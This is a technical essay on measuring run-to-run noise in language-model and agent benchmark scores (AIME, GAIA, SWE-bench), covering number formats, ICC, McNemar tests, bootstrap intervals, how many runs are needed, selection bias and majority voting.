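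Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 configurations: two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave at least two different outputs for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The outputs, which could run to 32,768 tokens, diverged after about 46 on average. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 (another 16-bit format, with finer steps) and zero in FP32. Two models that do not write long chains of reasoning varied much less in BF16, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9 points.

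These are the AIME 2024 scores for the DeepSeek model on one type of GPU, the A100:

| Format and number of GPUs | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 2 GPUs | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| BF16, 4 GPUs | 43.3% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| FP32, 2 or 4 GPUs | 43.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

The scores in BF16, a 16-bit number format, range from 11 to 16 correct answers out of 30 with the same model, prompts and temperature. A researcher who calls a commercial model over the internet normally doesn't control the number format, the GPUs or the batch size, so setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee a repeatable score.

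FP32 fixes this, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and gave the same score, 43.3%, in all six A100 configurations.

A repeatable score can still be a poor measure of the model's accuracy. With tokens sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the same model's pass@1 over 64 runs in FP32 was about 54%, 11 points above its repeatable greedy score. Part of that gap is probably because greedy decoding makes this model less accurate, since its six BF16 greedy scores average only 45.6%. The rest may be chance, because the greedy score depends on a single set of outputs. As Miller's true-or-false example showed, a temperature of zero can turn run noise into question noise, which repeating the run can't remove.

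Fixing the seed has a similar effect on sampled runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP32 scored 11.46% over 16 sampled runs in all six configurations, because the seeds made the software repeat the same draws. Fixed seeds make an experiment easier to check, but the score still depends on which seeds the researcher picked.

The AIME results from Yuan and colleagues give little support to their further argument that rounding adds variance to sampled scores, so evaluators who use BF16 may need many more runs. *A Sober Look* reports a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Sampling alone should therefore produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for 16-run averages and 0.8 for 64-run averages. Across the six configurations, the standard deviations for 16-run and 64-run averages were 1.7 and 0.4 points in BF16, and 1.2 and 0.7 in FP32. Rounding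 changes which response the model happens to generate, but an evaluator who already samples many responses gains little by eliminating it. The model's accuracy was also nearly the same in both formats, at 54.9% in BF16 and 54.4% in FP32 over all the 64-run averages.

### Sixty-four attempts at each GAIA question

Agents' scores on GAIA can vary between runs for more reasons than a model's scores on mathematics problems, because the agents also depend on search engines and web pages. In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues published the most thorough measurement so far. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 public questions. A language model, o4-mini, marked the answers, and any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong.

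They report accuracy and the ICC for each level but no standard deviation between runs. It can be calculated from those figures, because the within-question variance is μ(1 − μ)(1 − ICC), as used earlier for Level 3. For the whole set, the variance between runs is the average of the three levels' within-question variances, weighted by number of questions, divided by 165.

| Level (questions) | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o run SD | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 run SD |
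|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 3.8 points | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3.2 points |
| 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 2.6 points | 54.2% | 0.745 | 2.7 points |
| 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.1 points | 44.2% | 0.629 | 5.9 points |
| All (165) | 20.4% | | 2.0 points | 55.2% | | 2.0 points |

A standard deviation of 2.0 points is a little over three questions. Two single runs of the unchanged GPT-5 agent would differ by at least five questions, or 3 points, about a third of the time. On Level 3 alone, one standard deviation is about one and a half questions, each worth 3.8 points.

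These figures include the effects of random token choices, changing search results, timeouts and inconsistent marking. They don't include changes over longer periods, such as a provider updating its model or a web page disappearing, because all the attempts took place within a month.

Mustahsan and colleagues also studied how many attempts per question it takes to get a stable ICC. Their estimates fell as they added attempts. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the ICC was 0.428 with two attempts, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. They call this decline regression to the mean. They recommend 8 to 16 attempts for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

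Most of the fall in ICC seems to come from a bias in their formula. They estimate the between-question variance from the spread of the questions' average scores. With only a few attempts per question, those averages also contain run noise, which inflates the estimate by σ_w²/T (the within-question variance divided by the number of attempts). For GPT-5 on Level 1, this bias alone would produce an ICC of 0.80 with two attempts, and they report 0.797. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem without running dozens of extra attempts by subtracting σ_w²/T, as the standard ICC estimator does.

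### Does a real gain need a higher ICC?

According to the same paper, when a developer replaces one component of a larger system, "accuracy improvements are only trustworthy if ICC also improves". GPT-5 meets this condition, with a higher ICC than GPT-4o on all three GAIA levels. But the two agents have the same run noise on the full set, 2.0 points, so GPT-5's overall score is no more precise than GPT-4o's.

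The rule fails on other results in the paper. In a separate comparison of seven models on 50 GAIA questions, also with 64 attempts each, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 39.7% with an ICC of 0.756, and GPT-5 scored 59.4% with an ICC of 0.745. The rule would reject this gain of 19.7 points because the ICC fell slightly. But the standard error of the gain from run noise is only 0.6 points, so GPT-5 is certainly better on those 50 questions. The drop of 0.011 in the ICC is too small to mean much, since the paper advises aiming for a standard error of 0.03 or less when estimating an ICC.

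Accuracy and ICC conflict more sharply on FRAMES, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. On 50 of its questions, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5%, but GPT-5's ICC was much lower, at 0.496 against 0.735. GPT-5 was less repeatable, with within-question variance rising from about 0.06 to 0.09. But the ICC also fell because between-question variance halved, from 0.174 to 0.088, as expected when an agent gets better at questions it used to fail. The standard error of the 13.8-point gain due to run noise is 0.7 points.

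The rule can't work in general. Suppose an agent always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so its accuracy is 50% and its ICC is 1. A new version still always solves the first half and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. It does at least as well on every question and its accuracy rises to 75%, but its ICC falls to one third.

A higher ICC can make a score less precise as an estimate of accuracy on new questions. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30, and consider the first more reliable. If each agent ran ten times on 165 questions, the variance formula in the previous section would give a standard error for new questions of 2.9 points for the first and 2.1 for the second. The first agent's error is larger because more of its variance comes from differences between questions.

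The paper's concern with consistency is reasonable, because someone who builds a larger system around an agent needs to know whether it will succeed tomorrow on a task it solved today. Within-question variance measures consistency more directly, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting it as well. Whether a gain in accuracy is real depends instead on its size and standard error.

### Similar scores, different answers

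An agent's total score can stay nearly the same from run to run even when many of its individual answers change. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports four complete runs of GAIA's Level 1 by Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. Leni got 44, 43, 43 and 43 of the 53 questions right. The standard deviation of those scores is only 0.9 percentage points, which makes the agent look very stable.

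But five questions changed between right and wrong across the two runs the paper calls closest. An odd number of changes can't leave the total the same, so one run must have scored 44 and the other 43, with three questions changing in one direction and two in the other. If p is the agent's chance of getting a question right, the outcome changes between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). Five changes therefore suggest that p(1 − p) adds up to about 2.5 over the 53 questions, which gives the total a standard deviation of 1.6 questions, or 3.0 points, close to the 3.2 points for GPT-5 on the same level. With that much noise, the best and worst of four runs would usually be about three questions apart, so the near-identical scores were probably luck. Five changes are a small sample, but the four totals are even weaker evidence of how much noise there is between runs.

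The changing answers also affected an earlier company report, which gave Leni 47 of 53 questions on Level 1. Dastidar, writing for the company that makes Leni, found that this was a best-of-three result from repeated runs and replaced it with 44, removing the three questions gained by choosing among attempts.

A research group at Princeton has measured the consistency of a wider range of agents. Its paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), defines outcome consistency as the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over the questions, where p̂ is the agent's success rate on a question. A question scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The group's results page for GAIA, *Benchmark*, lists 15 agents with outcome consistencies from 0.58 to 0.84.

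Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), these scores can be converted into run noise:

standard deviation between runs ≈ √((1 − consistency) / 4n)

For 165 questions, a consistency of 0.84 corresponds to run noise of 1.6 points, and 0.58 corresponds to 2.5 points. The true noise is somewhat higher, because success rates measured over a few attempts tend to be closer to 0% or 100% than the true rates. GPT-5's result in the 64-attempt study corresponds to a consistency of about 0.74, which is inside the Princeton range. The two studies agree despite using different agents, scaffolds and scoring, so 2 points is a reasonable first guess for an agent on GAIA when nobody has measured its run noise.

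Consistency is a poor measure of an agent's quality. Four agents in Princeton's table tie for the highest consistency, 0.84, with accuracies of 68.5%, 73.3%, 79.2% and 12.9%. The last is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails. All four have roughly the same run-to-run noise, yet the ICC works out to about 0.81 for the agent with 68.5% accuracy and 0.64 for the one with 12.9%.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Reliability here includes outcome consistency and several other measures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton group suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

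Older Princeton figures need to be read with care because the group corrected its formula for the final version of the paper. Under the earlier formula, an agent's consistency was the share of questions on which all its attempts had the same outcome. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, which lists 12 agents with scores from 0.52 to 0.72, appears to use that formula. If it does, between 28% and 48% of the questions had mixed results, depending on the agent.

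### When many questions fail together

These conversions all assume that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others. A technical fault can break that assumption by spoiling many answers in the same run. Leni made four complete Level 1 runs and two more in which infrastructure failures left three or four questions unanswered. If the agent would otherwise have solved those questions, each of the two runs lost 6 to 8 points. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, an outage affected one of Leni's runs, which scored 356 out of 400. A repeat two days later scored 365. Ten tasks went from wrong to right and only one from right to wrong, a far more lopsided split than independent luck would normally produce.

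The ceiling on run noise can help reveal such problems. If attempts at 500 questions are independent, the standard deviation of scores across runs cannot exceed 2.2 points. *A Sober Look* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averages 51.7% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a value this high would arise by chance only about once in 500 tries. Something probably affected many answers in the same run, though the paper does not identify the cause. An evaluator who sees a spread like this should check the logs for crashes, timeouts and answers the marking software failed to read before treating it as ordinary run noise.

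## How many runs a comparison of two agents needs

A claimed gain is a difference between two scores, and chance affects both. If two agents each have a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Giving both agents the same questions removes part of the noise from the choice of questions, and repeating the runs reduces the run-to-run noise.

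### What shared questions cancel

Suppose the old agent has probability aᵢ of answering question i correctly and the new agent has probability bᵢ. Each runs T times on the same n questions. The luck of one agent's attempts has nothing to do with the luck of the other's, so their run noise adds up:

variance of the difference on these exact questions = (σ_w,old² + σ_w,new²) / (nT)

For a claim about questions like these, the evaluator has to add Var(bᵢ − aᵢ) / n, where

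Var(bᵢ − aᵢ) = Var(aᵢ) + Var(bᵢ) − 2 Cov(aᵢ, bᵢ)

The covariance is large when both agents do poorly on the same questions. An unusually hard set then lowers both scores and leaves the difference almost unchanged. If the new agent's chance of success were exactly five percentage points higher on every question, the difference would contain no question noise. None of this noise would cancel if the agents answered different sets, such as AIME 2024 for the old agent and AIME 2025 for the new one.

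Wang compared many pairs of models question by question and found that, for models of similar accuracy p, the total variance of the per-question difference is usually about p(1 − p). The difference between two single-run scores therefore has about the same standard error as either score alone. The table uses this rule to give the standard error of the difference for new questions, in percentage points, for two agents like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, with 28.7% accuracy and 4.8 points of run noise.

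| Runs per agent | Agents answer different questions | Agents answer the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 9.5 | 4.7 |

Repeating runs helps much more when both agents answer the same questions, because most of the remaining noise then comes from variation between runs. Wang's example for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, shows this on a set almost exactly the size of GAIA's public part. At 50% accuracy, with separate questions and one run, a difference has to reach about 12 points to be significant. Using the same questions or averaging over repeated runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Sharing questions may remove less noise on GAIA if one agent has a tool that the other lacks, since different questions will then be hard for each agent.

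For a similar case with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one to ten answers per question reduces the smallest reliably detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Both figures are too high because of an arithmetic error. With a correlation of 0.5, the shared questions halve the question variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12, but Miller reduces it only to 1/9. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points.

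### One run each: McNemar's test

The table below gives invented results for two agents on 30 AIME-style questions, with four runs each. Questions with the same pattern of results share a row. The last four columns count the outcomes in the first run alone.

| Questions | Old agent, correct of 4 | New agent, correct of 4 | Difference | Both right | Only new right | Only old right | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
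| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | +25 points | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | +50 points | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +50 points | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −25 points | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −25 points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **30** | **59.2%** | **69.2%** | **+10 points** | **15** | **6** | **3** | **6** |

In the first run the old agent solved 18 questions and the new one 21, a gain of 10 points. McNemar's test ignores the 21 questions on which the agents agreed and looks only at the other nine, which split 6 to 3 in favour of the new agent. If the agents were equally good, each of those nine would be a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

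p = 2 × (C(9,6) + C(9,7) + C(9,8) + C(9,9)) / 2⁹ = 260/512 = 0.51

So two equally good agents that disagreed on nine questions would produce a gap this large about half the time.

Under this test, a gain on a single run of AIME must be at least six questions, or 20 points, to be significant at the 5% level. If one agent solves five questions that the other misses, and the other solves none that the first misses, p = 0.063. With six such questions, p = 0.031. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example with 20 test cases, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The result is significant (p = 0.039), but the gain is 35 points.

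A 6–0 split on GAIA would be a gain of only 3.6 points, but such a split is unlikely. Based on the measured run noise, two runs of GPT-5 with search would differ on about 22 of the 165 questions. With 22 disagreements, a 16–6 split in the new agent's favor just misses significance (p = 0.052), so the new agent needs at least 17–5, a net gain of 12 questions, or 7.3 points.

Software often replaces the exact coin-toss calculation with an approximation, which works well when there are many disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, as there will be in almost any AIME comparison. The choice can change borderline results even on a large benchmark. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042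 questions was significant by the approximation (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054).

### Several runs each: the paired bootstrap

McNemar's test takes one mark per agent on each question. An evaluator with four runs could feed it 120 pairs of marks, but this would count repeated attempts as new questions. The paired bootstrap avoids the problem by averaging each agent's four marks first, which leaves one difference per question. A computer then

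1. draws 30 questions at random from the 30, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. averages the differences for the questions it drew;
3. repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages.

For the invented results, the interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. It excludes zero, so the gain is significant. The same 10-point gain in the first run was far from significant.

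Dividing the standard deviation of the 30 differences by √30 also gives the standard error, which is 4.4 points here. Run noise alone would give 4.0 points. Both methods include question noise, so they test for a gain on questions like these.

With only 30 questions, the interval is somewhat too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found for bootstrap intervals on small sets. The paired bootstrap was accurate in Kotawala's simulations, but those used 500 questions. A t-distribution with 29 degrees of freedom widens the example's interval, which then runs from 1 to 19 points and still narrowly excludes zero.

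The bootstrap has to resample questions, not whole runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which bootstrapping fewer than ten runs gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

### From run noise to a number of runs

On a fixed set of questions, an evaluator can calculate how many runs are needed from only the standard deviation across runs, s, and the size of the gain worth detecting, Δ. With T runs per agent, the difference between the two agents' average accuracies has a standard error of s√(2/T). At the 5% significance level, an observed difference counts as a gain if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

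The observed difference will be above the true gain half the time and below it half the time. A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would therefore pass the test only half the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. This requires the true gain to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/T)

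Solving for T gives

T = 2 × 2.80² × (s/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/Δ)²

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The run counts in the table are based on run-to-run noise of 4.8 points for AIME and 2.0 points for GAIA's public questions, and are rounded up.

| True gain | Runs per agent, AIME | Runs per agent, GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 1 |
| 5 points | 15 | 3 |
| 3 points | 41 | 7 |
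| 2 points | 91 | 16 |
| 1 point | 362 | 63 |

These counts assume that the evaluator already has a good estimate of s. A t-test that estimates s from three runs of each agent has only about 64% power to detect a 5-point gain on GAIA, and needs a fourth run of each to pass 80%. Estimating run noise from the question-level results avoids most of this loss of power.

If someone has already run the old agent many times in the same set-up, its average adds almost no noise to the comparison, and the new agent needs only half as many runs. Detecting a 3-point gain on GAIA then takes four runs of the new agent instead of seven.

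None of these run counts is enough to show a gain on new questions. Forty-one runs of each agent could be enough to show that one is 3 points better on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but the question noise in the difference would still be about 4.7 points by Wang's rule. Even with unlimited runs, a gain would have to exceed about 9 points to be significant for AIME-style problems in general. The same calculation for GPT-5's results on GAIA gives about 5 points.

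The formula also assumes that every run uses the same agent. Some methods let an agent improve its own prompts, notes or tools, and each application of the method produces a different agent. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) add the variance between these agents to the run variance. They measured both variances for seven such methods on four benchmarks, using over 1,000 independent applications. They also collected 171 results from nine papers, in which the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the 171 included a variance estimate. Detecting a 3.4-point gain would take about 5 applications of each method on the benchmark where it is easiest to detect and 23 on Terminal-Bench, where it is hardest. With one application each, the best of four methods would score highest on Terminal-Bench only 33% of the time, compared with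 25% by chance.

### Sixty thousand coding attempts

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is another large study of run noise in agents, this one on programming tasks. The researchers ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests that check whether the agent's fix works. They tested three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

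Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With the median standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues are therefore right that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

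They calculate the number of runs with the formula above. At the median noise, detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs per agent, a 2-point gain takes 9, and a 5-point gain takes 2. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 runs per agent at the lowest noise they observed and 51 at the highest.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points, no lower than at the recommended settings. One model's accuracy also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the scaffolds. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

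The formula also applies to GAIA, and small early differences presumably grow in the same way there, since GAIA agents also work in long chains of steps. The run counts differ because each benchmark has its own run noise. If GAIA questions were as unpredictable as these coding tasks, having 165 of them instead of 500 would raise the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.6 points. The measured value for two search agents is 2.0, so detecting a 1-point gain on GAIA takes 63 runs, compared with 36 on the coding tasks.

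Noise estimates don't transfer reliably even from one coding benchmark to another. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only the other 35 added noise. The average within-task variance works out to about 0.05, less than half the 0.11 implied by the median in the larger study.

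That experiment also ran its baseline in the same job queue as the agents it was testing. This would be good practice on GAIA, where web pages and search results change. If the old agent were run ten times in March and the new one ten times in June, the difference in their scores would also reflect three months of those changes.

### Rankings that change with repetition

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez et al., 2025) tested eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish and with two styles of prompt. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings had at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. But using three runs instead of one never changed whether a model differed significantly from the leader, Grok-4.

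These findings are compatible. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a ranking counted as changed if even one pair swapped. Grok-4 and o3-mini were only about 2 points apart overall, at 79.7% and 77.5%, so they could easily swap ranks. Most of the other models were so far behind Grok-4 that noise of 2 or 3 points made no difference.

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend two runs as a cheap default because the second run removed about 83% of the swaps in ranking. Two runs are reasonable for getting a steadier ranking, but they give weak support for a claim of a small gain. With two runs per agent, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power is 5.6 points on GAIA and 13.4 on AIME. Their precision figures are hard to interpret, because they report that the standard error fell by 5% between one run and three and describe this as roughly in line with the square-root law, but under that law it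 would fall by 42%.

Jarmak gives an example of a small lead that nearly disappeared with more runs. In a test of coding agents on five tasks, one configuration led the baseline by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead on that task, which had come from one unusually low baseline score, fell to zero, and the overall lead fell to 0.0035.

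### A gain from picking the best

Suppose a team runs the same agent k times and reports the highest score. If run scores are roughly normally distributed, that score will on average be a predictable number of standard deviations above the agent's true accuracy. The table converts this into points, using the same run noise as before.

| Number to choose from | Standard deviations above the truth | AIME | GAIA |
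|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.0 points | 3.7 points |

If the team compares its best run with a single run of an equally good competitor, the table shows the average gain it will report. On GAIA, picking the best of ten runs produces an average gain of 3 points, even though the team's agent is no better.

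The same thing happens, less visibly, when a team tries ten versions of a prompt or scaffold, runs each once and publishes the winner. If none of the changes has any effect, the ten scores are equivalent to ten runs of the same agent. The winner will beat a single run of the unchanged agent about 91% of the time, because that run has only a 1 in 11 chance of being the best of the 11. A significance test on the winner only partly protects against this. Even if the unchanged agent's accuracy were known exactly, at least one of ten useless variants would appear significantly better about 22% of the time.

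Zeng and colleagues studied automated methods that repeat this selection in a loop, proposing changes to an agent, scoring each one and keeping the highest scorer. On Terminal-Bench, comparing two candidates by one scored attempt each identified the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The recorded scores rose from round to round even though the agents did not improve.

A team can avoid the bias by choosing the variant on one set of runs and reporting its score on new ones. New runs remove the effect of luck in the first set, but the chosen variant may still do better on those questions than on others. Choosing on AIME 2024 and reporting on AIME 2025 addresses both problems. A team that wants to test all its variants on the same runs can instead use a stricter significance threshold. For ten variants, dividing the 5% significance level by ten raises the required number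 of runs by about 70%. Kotawala calculates that the required sample roughly doubles for 40 comparisons.

Adding runs until the gain becomes significant is another form of selection, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or using a test designed for repeated checks. In Kotawala's example, such a test needed about twice as much data.

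### Is ten the right number?

*A Sober Look* recommends at least ten runs per agent. With ten runs each, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power is 6.0 points on AIME and 2.5 on GAIA. Detecting a 3-point gain with the same power takes 41 runs per agent on AIME and seven on GAIA.

Ten runs also cost much less on AIME than on GAIA. On AIME they take 300 attempts at questions that usually need only a model's reasoning, while on GAIA they take 1,650 attempts with searches, web pages and tools. At the highest price listed on *GAIA Benchmark*, ten runs of one agent would cost about $17,000. Jarmak suggests a minimum of three runs, enough to detect a 4.6-point gain on GAIA. Three runs seem a fair compromise for an expensive agent if its developers claim no smaller gain.

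Bjarnason and colleagues accept that one run may be enough to detect a large gain, such as 10 points on their benchmark. The formula supports this, since it gives a single run of each agent 80% power to detect a gain of about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, 8 on GAIA and 19 on AIME. GPT-5 with search beats GPT-4o with search by 35 points on GAIA, a gap large enough to detect with far fewer than 64 runs.

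Those thresholds apply to true gains, but papers report observed gains. Suppose a new agent is really 3 points better on GAIA and its developers run each agent once. The observed difference will be significant only if it exceeds 5.5 points, which will happen by chance about 18% of the time, and the significant differences will average about 7 points. If developers publish mainly their significant results, papers based on single runs will tend to exaggerate real gains. Running each agent once more is an inexpensive way to check a surprisingly large gain, which will usually shrink if it was mostly luck.

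A large gain can also be repeatable without the agent having become more capable. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest gains reported for self-improving agents on 12 benchmarks, many of them between 10 and 40 points. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions, often just to match the answer format the scorer accepted, typically reproduced 90% of the gain. When they fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

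## Majority-vote accuracy and its noise

Majority-vote accuracy (maj@k), which scores only the most frequent of k answers to each question, is usually higher than pass@1. A maj@k score can change by several points when the vote is repeated, because the k attempts at a question produce only one vote result, right or wrong. This noise is easy to overlook because a score based on many attempts looks more reliable than one from a single run.

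### Why voting helps

Voting over a language model's answers goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 solutions to each question and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution made almost no difference (74.1%).

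Their explanation was that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, give the same reason, that there are many ways to get a question wrong but few ways to get it right. Their model, Minerva, is PaLM with extra training on mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 21.8% with a single sampled attempt, 26.5% with a greedy one and 42.0% with a vote over 256 attempts.

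### The chance that the correct answer wins

Suppose an agent gives the correct answer to a question with probability p₁ and various wrong answers with probabilities p₂ to pₘ. After k independent attempts, the probability of a particular set of vote counts n₁ to nₘ is given by the multinomial formula:

P(n₁, …, nₘ) = k! / (n₁! × … × nₘ!) × p₁^n₁ × … × pₘ^nₘ

The probability q that the vote is correct is the sum of these terms over every set of counts in which n₁ is the largest. If the correct answer is one of t answers tied for first place, a random tie-break adds 1/t of that term. Maj@k is the average of q over the questions.

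In every row of the table, the agent answers the question correctly 40% of the time. The rows differ only in how its wrong answers are spread.

| Wrong answers | One attempt | Three votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same one | 40% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Two, with probabilities of 35% and 25% | 40% | 42.2% | 100% |
| Never the same one twice | 40% | 49.6% | 100% |

In the middle row, the correct answer gets two or three of the three votes with probability 0.352. All three answers differ with probability 0.21, and the correct one then wins a third of the tie-breaks, which adds 0.07.

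The tie rule matters most when k is small. With two votes and random tie-breaks, maj@2 equals pass@1 because a random choice settles every disagreement. If a question has a 60% chance of a correct answer and only one possible wrong answer, maj@2 is 60% with random tie-breaks, 36% if ties count as wrong, and 84% if they count as correct. Picking the tied answer that appeared first is as fair as picking one at random, but picking the smallest number is not.

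### What more votes can achieve

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as a way to estimate the model's distribution of answers. More samples make that estimate more accurate, but they don't change the distribution.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as k grows, maj@k approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) derived bounds for a single question in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*. As k grows, the chance of a correct vote tends to 1 if the correct answer is the most likely one, and to 0 if a wrong answer is.

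Majority voting can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent has a 55% chance of solving each question, and another always solves the same 70% of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher pass@1, 70% to 55%, but with enough votes the first approaches 100% while the second stays at 70%.

Other ways of combining attempts can recover a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model reads several parallel solutions and then works out a final answer. In a test on 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each, it correctly answered many questions that fewer than half of the attempts had got right. On questions that more than half had got right, it succeeded over 98% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote, which would have been right on all of them.

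### How many votes a close question needs

The number of votes needed depends mainly on the gap between the two most likely answers. In an appendix, Lewkowycz and colleagues count the leading answer as unidentified while its share of the votes, less two standard errors, is still below the runner-up's share plus two standard errors:

p₁ − 2√(p₁(1 − p₁)/k) < p₂ + 2√(p₂(1 − p₂)/k)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the leading answer and the runner-up, whichever of them is correct. Solving for k gives

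k < 4 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The squared bracket is largest, at 1, when both probabilities are one half, so 4/(p₁ − p₂)² votes are always enough by this standard. (The printed formula leaves out the square, but the final bound is the same.) With 64 votes, the smallest resolvable gap is about 25 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues have a stricter bound. Each attempt adds 1 to the leader's margin over a rival, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the average change is at least the gap δ between the top two answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms can stray from its average, then limits the chance that the margin is zero or negative after k attempts. Adding up this chance over all rivals gives

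P(the vote misses the leading answer) ≤ |A| × exp(−kδ²/2)

where |A| is the number of possible answers, which is 1,000 for AIME. The table compares both bounds with the number of votes that actually gives a 95% chance of finding the leader when there are only two answers.

| Probabilities of the two answers | Votes needed | Bound from Lewkowycz and colleagues | Bound from Wu and colleagues, 1,000 answers |
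|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 9 | 16 | 80 |
| 62.5% and 37.5% | about 41 | 64 | 317 |
| 55% and 45% | about 270 | 400 | 1,981 |
| 52% and 48% | about 1,690 | 2,500 | 12,380 |

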